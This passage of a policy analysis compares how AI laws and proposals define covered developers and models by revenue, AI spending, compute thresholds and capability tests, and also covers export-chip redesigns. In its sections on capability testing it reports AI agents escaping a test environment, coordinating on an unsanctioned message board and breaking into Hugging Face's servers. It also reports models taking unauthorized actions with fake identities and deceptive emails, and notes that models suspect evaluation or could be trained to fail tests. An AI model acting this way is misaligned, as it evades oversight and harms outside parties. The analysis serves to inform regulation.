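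The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft in July, has no revenue floor for its lowest tier. Its two higher tiers each combine a revenue floor with a test of how much the company has spent on developing AI. Both tiers look back over 36 months, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Large developers must publish a safety framework and pay for an annual compliance audit. Very large developers must also retain a licensed outside body to judge whether their precautions are adequate.

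The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June has a single tier. It combines a lower compute threshold with two alternative financial tests, and a developer that meets neither financial test has no duties under the framework.

| Law or proposal | Who has any duties | Who has heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Anyone who trains a foundation model with more than 10^26 FLOP | Those with gross revenue above $500 million a year |
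| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | The same, if gross revenue exceeds $50 million | Those with gross revenue above $500 million a year |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill) | Anyone who trains a foundation model with more than 10^26 FLOP | *Large:* revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. *Very large:* revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending |
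| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI (adjusted for inflation) or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development | No separate tier |

The two $1 billion thresholds in the table cover different periods. The FRONTIER Act's threshold applies to total spending over three years, so a developer can reach it by spending an average of about $333 million a year, a third of the annual amount required by Anthropic's test.

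Anthropic's test also counts only "AI-derived" revenue, a term the framework does not define. Revenue from chatbot subscriptions clearly qualifies, but it is much less clear whether a search engine's advertising income does, now that AI models help rank the results and choose the advertisements. Gross revenue is a cruder measure, but it appears in a company's accounts and is much less open to dispute.

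### Whose revenue counts

A revenue test has to specify which companies' revenue to add together. Otherwise, a large group could avoid the test by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary that sells nothing. SB 53 adds the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer. If a start-up with $30 million in revenue belongs to a telephone company with $480 million, their combined revenue of $510 million makes the start-up a large frontier developer. New York and the FRONTIER Act also count affiliates. Anthropic's framework does not mention them, so a legislature that adopted its test would have to add them.

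The words "common control" cover sister companies as well as parents and subsidiaries. In 2024 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had little revenue, but Musk also controlled the social network X, which had well over $500 million. If SB 53 had been in force, X's revenue would have made xAI a large developer. A cloud company that owns 15% of a laboratory does not normally control it, so the cloud company's revenue does not count, even if it supplies most of the laboratory's money and chips.

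### Regulating the company instead of the model

In the state laws, the company's size only adjusts duties that a model has already triggered. Dean Ball, a policy writer, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, would give the company a much larger role. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they argue that rules for the most serious risks should apply to the companies that develop the most powerful AI, and not to single models or to particular uses. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

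1. A single model is an unstable unit. Developers keep retraining, combining and replacing models, and extra computation during inference can make the same model more capable.
2. Much of the risk comes from how the whole company behaves. A laboratory may guard its research secrets badly, ignore an employee's warning, or let unreleased models do its own research, and none of these failures belongs to one model.
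3. A rule about such conduct should therefore apply to the company and cover everything it does in developing AI.
4. Spending on AI research and development is a reasonable way to pick out these companies. They give $1 billion a year as an example. A start-up that spends far less than this would not have to worry about the rules.

The second step of the argument is the most persuasive. State legislators have partly accepted it, since the safety frameworks in SB 53 and the RAISE Act must address internal use, security and governance across the company. The argument is weaker as a guide to which companies should have to write a framework. A law can be right to regulate a company's conduct even if the company's budget is a poor sign of how dangerous that conduct is.

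The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the state working group's final report, concludes that generic developer-level thresholds are generally undesirable at present, because simple facts about a company, such as its number of employees, do not reflect how the AI industry works. A headcount threshold could miss a company that trains a leading model with a few hundred people and cover a retailer with 100,000 employees that trains none.

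The report criticizes generic measures such as headcount and gross revenue, which apply to a supermarket as easily as to an AI laboratory. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger is AI research spending, which is specific to the activity, so the criticism applies less to it than to the gross-revenue test that California enacted three months later in SB 53. SB 53 reduces the problem by applying its revenue test only to companies that already meet its compute test.

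### Four developers under three tests

The four invented companies below illustrate the differences. Each has trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, has no affiliates, and has had constant revenue and spending for three years.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Annual AI research spending | State laws | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded laboratory with no product | None | $2 billion | Lighter duties | Lighter duties | Full duties |
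| Small firm with one dangerous model | $40 million | $150 million | Lighter duties | Lighter duties | None |
| Conglomerate with a minor AI unit | $60 billion, with $20 million from AI | $200 million | Heavier duties | Lighter duties | None |
| Foreign open-weight developer | $100 million | $500 million | Lighter duties | Heavier duties (large) | None |

A trigger of $1 billion a year in research spending, like Ball and Ramakrishnan's example, gives the same results as Anthropic's framework in all four cases.

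The laboratory with no product is a realistic case. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the following spring without selling anything. Revenue tests handle such a company badly. The state laws require a release report only when a developer deploys a model, so a laboratory that keeps its model for its own researchers has few duties beyond reporting incidents. Yet internal use of a powerful model is one of the risks that the laws' safety frameworks are supposed to address. The FRONTIER Act has the same flaw despite its spending test. The laboratory in this example has spent $6 billion in three years, six times the large tier's $1 billion threshold, but escapes that tier because its revenue is below $50 million. It is hard to see whom this revenue floor protects, since a company that can spend $1 billion on AI is not a small business.

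Neither Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach nor Anthropic's deals well with small firms that build dangerous models. A model that can help somebody make a biological weapon is no less dangerous because its developer had only $40 million in revenue. A defender could reply that dangerous abilities will appear first at companies that spend billions, but compute thresholds rest on the same assumption, and small firms may catch up quickly.

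The FRONTIER Act would partly remedy this by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend any frontier developer's model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the developer's size. But the Secretary would first have to learn of the danger. Only very large developers would need an outside body that is obliged to report it, so the government would depend mostly on a small firm's own reports.

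A gross revenue test puts a conglomerate that mostly sells groceries but has trained a frontier model in the same tier as a leading AI laboratory. That is too broad if the purpose is to identify companies at the center of AI development. It matters less if the purpose is to exempt companies that can't afford to comply, because the conglomerate can afford to and chose to train the model. The FRONTIER Act's spending test classifies the conglomerate more sensibly because it measures the group's spending on AI.

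**Foreign open-weight developers.** A developer earns nothing directly from giving a model away, so its revenue is a poor measure of how many people use the model. Counting affiliates' revenue can change whether a developer is covered. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and Liang Wenfeng controls both, so the fund's revenue would count toward DeepSeek's under SB 53. An Illinois or California official would still have trouble obtaining a Chinese hedge fund's accounts.

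The RAISE Act applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Morrison Foerster notes that SB 53 is not expressly limited to developers based in California and may therefore apply to those abroad. But a duty to maintain a safety framework is hard to enforce against a company with no office, staff or assets that a court can reach. This weakens rules for developers more than rules for whoever hosts a model inside the country.

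### The dispute over the 10^25 draft

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The next day, David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to its compute threshold. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his November 30 argument that 10^25 FLOPs is about a hundredth of what leading models now take, and that rich laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

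Sacks is right that a start-up can reach 10^25 operations. H100 chips running at half their peak speed need about 5.6 million chip-hours to perform that many. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $11 million, which many venture-funded companies could pay. Few of them could pay for a run of 10^26 operations, which costs about $112 million.

Whether the draft meets the objection therefore depends on its other conditions. Anthropic's June framework meets it fully, because a developer has duties only if it passes a money test as well as the compute test. An Anthropic spokesperson told reporters that the bill "represents the proposals outlined" in that framework (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026), but the two documents differ in scope. The lower of the draft's two tiers covers anyone in interstate or foreign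 commerce who has trained or started to train a model above the 10^25 compute threshold (Rijo, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, 2026). That tier has no revenue condition. The draft's $500 million revenue test can exempt a start-up from the upper tier's duties, but the start-up is still a frontier developer.

How much this would cost depends on which duties apply to the lower tier. Rijo's summary says the "biggest AI labs" would publish safety plans and pay outside evaluators, which suggests that the expensive duties apply to the upper tier. If so, a start-up's duties might resemble the release and incident reporting that New York requires of small developers. A start-up that offers such a model in Europe already has heavier obligations, because the EU applies its systemic-risk duties from 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute, regardless of revenue.

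"Most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration if it refers to companies that train large models from scratch, because most start-ups build on somebody else's model. Sacks's claim is more plausible if the draft also covers start-ups that fine-tune those models. The draft's total includes later fine-tuning, as SB 53's does. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. A start-up that fine-tunes it for a few thousand dollars ends up with a model above the threshold, and a regulator could argue that the start-up has "trained" a frontier model. The draft could largely prevent this by copying SB 53's test of how much computing power *the person* has used.

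Both sides have money at stake. Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in start-ups that benefit from a higher threshold. Anthropic is proposing rules for itself and its closest rivals. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in August 2026 that the company tries "very hard" to design proposals that slow frontier companies and favor smaller competitors, citing exemptions based on revenue or spending. The June test fits that description. It would also burden Anthropic less than it might seem, since the company said when endorsing SB 53 that it already followed many of the practices the law would require.

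Safety advocates, by contrast, criticized the draft as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks Anthropic's business interests shaped it. A company can gain from light duties on itself as well as from heavy duties on its rivals, so a wide definition does not prove that the drafter wanted strict regulation.

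Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the draft could be improved and responded to four main criticisms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, lists them as preemption of state law, the power to block models, the risk thresholds, and updates, with no separate item for the burden on start-ups. Copying the June money test into the draft's lower tier would address Sacks's objection, but it would also exempt a small firm with one dangerous model from every duty in the bill.

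## Frontier models defined by what they can do

A small firm with one dangerous model avoids the heavier duties under all the financial tests, and it also avoids the compute thresholds if it trained the model with little compute. A capability test could cover that firm because it applies to any model with a specified dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, regardless of how the developer trained the model or how little money the developer makes.

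A model's ability to break into networks is much closer to the danger than a proxy such as training compute, but the ability is not always harmful, since a bank can use it to find holes in its own network before a criminal does. Regulators cannot observe an ability directly, so the law relies on scores from tests. These tests are usually benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

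The table compares the tests in two presidential orders and early drafts of California's SB 1047 with a definition from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses this definition to set the scope of the independent audits it proposes.

| Definition | What the model has to do | Who judges | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023), "dual-use foundation model" | Perform very well at tasks that pose a serious security risk, or be easy to modify so that it does | Not settled; a compute count stood in | Revoked January 2025 |
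| SB 1047, early drafts (2024) | Probably match a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024 | The developer, at first | Removed before the bill passed |
| Brundage and colleagues (2026) | Perform no more than a year behind the best | Left open | A proposal |
| Executive Order 14409 (2026), "covered frontier model" | Reach a classified level of ability in cyber operations | The director of the National Security Agency | In force |

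### Dual-use foundation models

Executive Order 14110 defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by how it was built. It had to be a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that was useful in many contexts. The remaining condition concerned ability. The model had to perform at a high level at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health and safety, or be easy to modify so that it would. The order gave three examples:

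- making it much easier for non-experts to design, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws
- evading human control through deception or concealment

Models could meet the definition even if they had safeguards. A model that could explain how to make a nerve agent still counted if the chatbot built on it refused to discuss nerve agents. This was sensible, because a little fine-tuning can remove such refusals.

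The order did not specify a test or score for "high levels of performance", or how much a change could cost before a model no longer counted as "easily modified", although a skilled team with $100,000 can make changes that a hobbyist cannot. It told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for the duty to report, and used a threshold of 10^26 operations in the meantime. That threshold was still in place when President Trump revoked the order, so the list of dangerous abilities showed what the government feared but never determined in practice who had to report.

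### Performance like that of a larger model

Drafts of SB 1047 from the spring of 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. To include models that do as well with less training, they also covered any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform about as well on commonly used benchmarks as one trained with that many operations in 2024.

The clause required a forecast, so a developer could apply it before training. But when the bill was introduced in February 2024, no developer had announced a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A start-up would have had to guess whether its planned model would match the performance of such a model, when perhaps none existed.

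The clause also named a year, which fixed its standard at the 2024 level. It was meant to cover a few borderline models, but as training methods improved it would have covered more and more ordinary ones, eventually including those of university laboratories.

The legislature removed the clause before passing the bill. California's final text defines covered models by compute and cost alone, and addresses ability in the developer's duties. Before releasing a covered model, the developer would have had to assess whether it was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere would not have counted.

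A vague test of ability is better placed in a law's duties than in its definitions. Developers cannot tell whether they have any duties at all if the test is in a definition, whereas putting it in a duty leaves a known group of developers unsure only about how careful to be.

### A year behind the state of the art

Brundage and colleagues define frontier systems as general-purpose ones "whose performance is no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art". They wrote this definition to set the scope of an auditing system, but it is short enough that a legislature might borrow it. The EU AI Act similarly compares models with the most advanced ones.

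A relative definition needs no amendment as the field advances, and it also covers models like DeepSeek's R1, which roughly matched a leading model despite its small training run.

The one-year limit is hard to apply in a fast-moving field, because a year can separate models that barely manage a task from models that have mastered it. A regulator could take the best score that any model had achieved twelve months earlier and cover every model that now matches it. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Under this method, a model that scored 5% in July 2026 would have been within a year of the state of the art, two months before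 GPT-6 Astra solved almost all the problems.

The state of the art may also be secret. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's civilian office for testing AI, has evaluated "state-of-the-art models that remain unreleased". If those models set the standard, a smaller developer cannot work out how far behind it is, but counting only released models sets the standard below what the leading laboratories can do.

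A relative definition also measures a model's rank rather than its danger. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen will still be able to do so two years later, but by then it may be too far behind the leaders to count as a frontier model. The leading models would count even if no model could cause serious harm. The definition therefore suits audits of the leading companies, which Brundage and colleagues want, better than it suits a law aimed at a particular harm.

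### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. Its main category is the "covered frontier model", a term that the order does not define, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. Instead it sets up a procedure:

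1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is the country's signals intelligence agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified benchmarking process to measure "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. The NSA's director consults other officials and decides the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model.
3. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
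4. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold.
5. If it does, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and may help to choose those partners.

The order is less clear about who decides on a particular model. It assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director right after a sentence about setting the threshold, but mentions only "the Federal Government" when it describes a developer asking about its own model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the order as making the director responsible for both setting the threshold and deciding on particular models. This reading is more likely because the order names nobody else.

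The fourth and fifth steps are voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize any mandatory license or preclearance for AI models. An earlier draft allowed the government 90 days of access. Trump rejected that draft hours before the planned signing, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

Christopher Koopman, who runs a policy group called the Abundance Institute, wrote that a developer can decline the program but not the label. In practice, this is probably true only after a model is released. The NSA can test a public model much as any customer could, but it cannot run a benchmark on a model that exists only in its developer's data center. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, did not disclose whether any developer had given the NSA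 an unreleased model.

The order attaches no duty or penalty to the label "covered frontier model". The label partly works as a recommendation, because the order tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

### What was finished by August and what stayed secret

The benchmark and the framework for voluntary access were both due by August 1. On August 3 a White House official announced that the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official's statement did not mention the benchmark. Officials went through the framework with companies the next day, and people briefed on the meetings described parts of it to reporters.

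Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports on a framework that covers frontier models only if they are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download.

The test in the order depends on measured cyber ability, but the reported definition adds a condition about how the developer distributes the model, which has no bearing on what the model can do. Two models with the same score on the NSA's benchmark would be treated differently if only one had published weights. Nolan (2026) observes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the exclusion also seems to leave out the open Chinese models that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

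The benchmark and the threshold are classified. The framework is unclassified, but the White House chose to keep it private. The official told Axios that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* (2026). The administration has also not named the trusted partners or explained how it picks them.

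The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four agencies on September 1 under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, the participants' identities, the terms they agreed to and the criteria for granting access. The request expressly excludes the classified benchmarks and thresholds.

### The complaint about a secret test

A developer can estimate a model's training compute in advance, but not its score on a classified benchmark. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the NSA's threshold, and notes that the public had no chance to comment on the criteria. Koopman objects that developers can neither see nor contest the benchmark. The order has no appeal process and states that it creates no rights enforceable in court.

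On August 3, five Democratic senators asked the administration which agencies would classify models as security risks, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*.

An unseen test matters more when something depends on the result, and in June the government showed that it was willing to restrict models. On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic. The directive led to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, being suspended worldwide within ninety minutes, according to Protect Democracy, and the department lifted the controls on June 30. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*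 (2026). Both steps came weeks before the threshold was due. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, took the export controls as a clear message about how voluntary the program was. The controls rested on a separate legal power, but a developer deciding whether to cooperate would be unlikely to ignore them.

The argument for secrecy is that disclosure could weaken security. Campus Technology notes that detailed benchmarks for offensive hacking could help malicious actors evaluate or improve their own systems. A published test is also easier to game, because a developer can train a model on the tasks or train it to fail them. The threshold might also reveal which attacks American networks cannot withstand.

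These are good reasons to hide the tasks but weaker reasons to hide the threshold completely. The NSA could describe the threshold in general terms, for example as the ability to find and exploit an unknown flaw in widely used software without human help. This would teach attackers very little, because Anthropic had already told the public that its first Mythos model could find such flaws. The security argument barely applies to the procedure, including who runs the test, how long it takes and who hears an objection.

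### Testing a model to learn whether it must be tested

Even an open capability test is circular. A law cannot require evaluations only for models with dangerous abilities, because nobody knows which models have them until they have been evaluated. The law needs another criterion for choosing which models to test first. Under Executive Order 14409, developers mostly decide for themselves whether to take part, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline.

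Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are as close to release as possible, according to Axios. Testing at that stage makes the results more accurate, because an early version may change a great deal before launch. But it doesn't cover the months when the developer uses the model internally.

A definition that first applies when a model is ready for launch can apply too late, because models can be dangerous in the months before. In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 transcripts and found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and some 700 had taken part in the attack, as Protect Democracy recounts. Security researchers at OpenAI traced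 the behavior back to early May, according to Nolan.

A compute threshold can apply before a model is trained. A capability test could too if, like the early drafts of SB 1047, it were based on what the developer expects the model to be able to do. But the developer would then have to predict specific abilities, which is much harder than estimating compute.

### How hard the testers try

A model's score depends on the prompt, the tools it has, the time it gets and the number of attempts. Suppose a model produces a working cyberattack in 5% of attempts, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

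1 − 0.95^n

A model that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. A law that covered models with at least a 50% chance of success would cover this one only if the testers allowed at least fourteen attempts. Allowing many attempts is realistic for cyberattacks, because an attacker can see at once whether an attack has worked and try again. It is less realistic for a biological weapon, where each attempt may take weeks of laboratory work.

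Passing a capability test proves that a model has the ability, but a model may fail only because the testers gave up too soon. A developer that tests its own model has a reason to stop early if a high score brings new duties. A statute that uses such a test therefore needs rules on effort, such as how many attempts testers must make and whether they must first switch off the model's safeguards.

More thorough testing can also cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute gave two models internet access and turned off key safety filters during cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026. Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Nolan. The models created fake GitHub identities and sent deceptive emails. The institute is now adding network controls and live monitoring, which will make such tests safer but probably slower and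 more expensive.

Models also often suspect that someone is evaluating them, which weakens any inference from their behavior in a test to their behavior in use.

### Saturated benchmarks and missing ones

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the top that their scores no longer distinguish them. FrontierMath Tier 4 became saturated in fourteen months. This shows how quickly a test can stop being useful to a legislature, although mathematical skill is not the danger these laws address. If a statute in July 2025 had covered every model that scored above 50% on Tier 4, it would have covered no models at first. By September 2026 it would have covered the leading model, and cheaper ones would presumably follow.

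Whether saturation is a problem depends on the test. If a score of 50% meant that a model could take down a power grid, the law should cover every model that scored at least that high, however many there were. Saturation is a bigger problem when the score is used to identify unusually advanced models. It also undermines definitions that compare models with each other, because the difference between 97% and 98% may be due to chance.

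Cyber ability is spreading in a similar way. Anthropic withheld its first Mythos model from the public because it was so good at finding unknown software flaws. By late August, according to Defense One, several developers had introduced models with similar abilities. A threshold set just below the first Mythos model's cyber ability would have covered one company's models in the spring and a growing number of models by the end of the summer.

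A capability test also covers only the abilities its designers chose to measure. The benchmark in Executive Order 14409 concerns cyber operations, while Executive Order 14110 also listed weapons of mass destruction and evasion of human control. A biology model that could help design a pathogen might score zero on the NSA's benchmark, and it might also fall far below the states' compute threshold, as the protein model ESM3 does. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, told Cybersecurity Dive that capability assessments are limited by the quality of the threat models behind them.

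Adding the missing abilities to a legal definition also requires ways to test for them. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. The framework would require evaluations for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and AI that speeds up its own development. Khan finds no agreed evaluation method for any of these, and no accepted measurement at all for loss of control or self-accelerating development. The proposal also relies on the term "severe risk" without defining it. A legislature that put such a term in a statute would not know which models it had covered until someone developed a test.

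### Retesting, extra measures and outside evaluators

One response to these problems is to test models repeatedly. CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI allow it to evaluate models before and after release, and it had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time it announced the agreements, according to MeriTalk. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Retesting would detect capabilities that a model gains when its developer gives it new tools or users learn to prompt it more effectively. But a released model could then become covered by the law without its developer changing anything, and the law would have to specify what the developer must do in that case.

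Using several measures reduces the chance of missing an ability but produces more false alarms. Suppose a law covers any model flagged by at least one of five independent tests, and each test wrongly flags 5% of harmless models. The law would then cover about 23% of harmless models. That is tolerable if the law only requires a closer look at the models it covers, but much less so if it bans them.

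Outside evaluators address the worry that whoever sets or takes the test has an interest in the result. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside check for errors. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MITRE's national security center and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models under the classified benchmark while the agencies keep the final decision. The centers don't rely on developers for money, and their staff already work in secure facilities, so they could check a result without publishing the tasks. But because they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, they would be less independent of the agency whose work they were checking than of Anthropic or OpenAI.

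Private auditors have different limits. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and say an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible. An outside evaluation today can confirm much of what a developer discloses, but it could miss a version of the model the developer keeps hidden.

Published results would let other researchers check the evaluators. In June 2026, after reports that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, sent a letter asking the administration to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's role and mentioned CAISI's public reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models. Outsiders can compare such reports with a developer's claims, but cannot use them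 to determine whether the NSA has applied its own threshold consistently.

Evaluating what models can do takes time and skilled staff. OpenAI's proposal would make a CAISI evaluation mandatory before release, but developers could launch anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would work only as well as CAISI could keep up with new models. Khan also suggests that, because there are only about five frontier laboratories, the government might assess their models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors would.

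## Avoidance: staying outside a definition

A company that knows how a law defines what it regulates also knows what to change to stay outside the law. Sometimes the change serves the legislature's purpose. In early 2021 a federal judge approved Facebook's $650 million settlement of a BIPA suit. That November, Facebook announced that it would shut down its face recognition system and delete the templates of more than a billion people. Deleted templates can't be stolen, so the change removed much of the risk along with the legal duties.

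Other changes leave the risk about the same. A shop that replaces face recognition with equally accurate gait recognition can still track its customers, but it no longer needs their written consent because gait is not on BIPA's list. This kind of redesign is normally lawful. Justice Holmes wrote in a 1916 tax case that a party on the safe side of a legal line is no worse off legally for using everything the law permits.

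Concealment differs from avoidance because the law still covers what the company is doing. In December 2025, the U.S. Justice Department described a smuggling network that had put a made-up company's labels on Nvidia chips bound for China. The exports were already illegal, so inspections and penalties might have helped, but a better definition would not have.

A good redesign can be hard to tell from an evasive one. The most useful test is whether the change makes the harm that worried the legislature less likely. In *Zellmer v. Meta*, Facebook deleted face signatures immediately, which made a leak less likely, but its software still scanned the faces of people who had never agreed to it.

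### Why a number invites redesign

Suppose a law applies above 10^26 operations and a developer plans a training run of 1.02 × 10^26. Cutting the run by about 3%, to 9.9 × 10^25, takes the model outside the law. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls roughly with the 0.05 power of training compute, so the cut would increase the error by:

(1.02 / 0.99)^0.05 − 1 ≈ 0.15%

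The developer's duties change abruptly at the threshold, while the model's abilities change only gradually, so a developer slightly above the threshold has a good reason to move slightly below it. No user would notice the difference, and the model would be about as dangerous as before. A vague standard weakens this incentive because developers don't know exactly how far they would have to go, but for the same reason it gives them less warning of when the law applies.

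Developers are normally less tempted to avoid a threshold the further their plans exceed it. A developer planning 2 × 10^26 operations would have to give up half its training to stay within a limit of 10^26. But if a law covers only products that have two features together, a manufacturer can avoid it even with a product far above the threshold, by giving up whichever feature matters less to its customers.

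### The A800 and the H800

The best-documented example comes from U.S. export controls on AI chips. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require a license for sending the most powerful AI chips to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a license only if it met two conditions:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.
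- Its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to 4,800 or more.

The first condition matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips, which constantly have to exchange results. Nvidia's A100, then widely used for training, met both conditions. It exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second and performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second (312 × 16 = 4,992).

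Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800. Lenovo Press lists the same 312 trillion operations for it, while Nvidia's datasheet lists a data rate of 400 gigabytes per second. An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters, in a story published by The Express Tribune, that the chip "meets the US Government's clear test for reduced export control". Wayne Lam, an analyst quoted in HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*, called it a "repackaged A100".

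The drafters had anticipated some simpler ways to avoid the rule. It covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the higher data rate, so a software limit that the buyer could remove would not have exempted a chip. Nvidia accordingly stressed that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit. The rule also added together the computing power of a chip's different kinds of processing unit, so designers could not avoid the rule by dividing that power among them. Neither clause applied to a chip that really was slower in one respect.

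Nvidia did the same with the A100's successor, the H100. *NVIDIA Prepares H800 Adaptation of H100 GPU for the Chinese Market* reports that the H800 had restrictions similar to the A800's. Its data rate was 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100, but its main computing speed for AI was unchanged.

Slower connections make training harder, so the redesign reduced the risk somewhat. But engineers can partly compensate by having chips exchange less data, or exchange it while they are computing. The export rule was supposed to limit China's ability to develop advanced AI, but DeepSeek trained V3, one of the strongest models of the time and the basis for R1, on 2,048 H800s, which complied with the rule.

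### The new metrics of October 2023

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the data-rate condition. It kept the product of speed and bit length, now called "total processing performance". A chip scoring 4,800 or more needed a license however slowly it exchanged data, so the rule now covered both the A800 and the H800.

The agency also added a measure called performance density, a chip's total processing performance divided by its area in square millimeters. Without it, a buyer could have combined many small chips that each scored below 4,800. A data-center chip with a score as low as 1,600 was now in the most restricted group if its density was at least 5.92. Chips of moderate density fell into a group with a lighter procedure, starting at a score of 2,400.

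Chips not designed or marketed for data centers remained exempt if they scored below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, scored about 5,300, so the company made a slower version for China that scored about 4,700.

Within weeks of the new rule, reports appeared of another data-center chip for China, the H20, which scored just under 2,400.

| Chip | Data rate (gigabytes per second) | Total processing performance | 2022 conditions | 2023 conditions |
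|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | Not covered | Covered |
| H100 | 900 | About 15,800 | Covered | Covered |
| H800 | 400 | About 15,800 | Not covered | Covered |
| H20 | 900 | About 2,370 | Not covered | Not covered |

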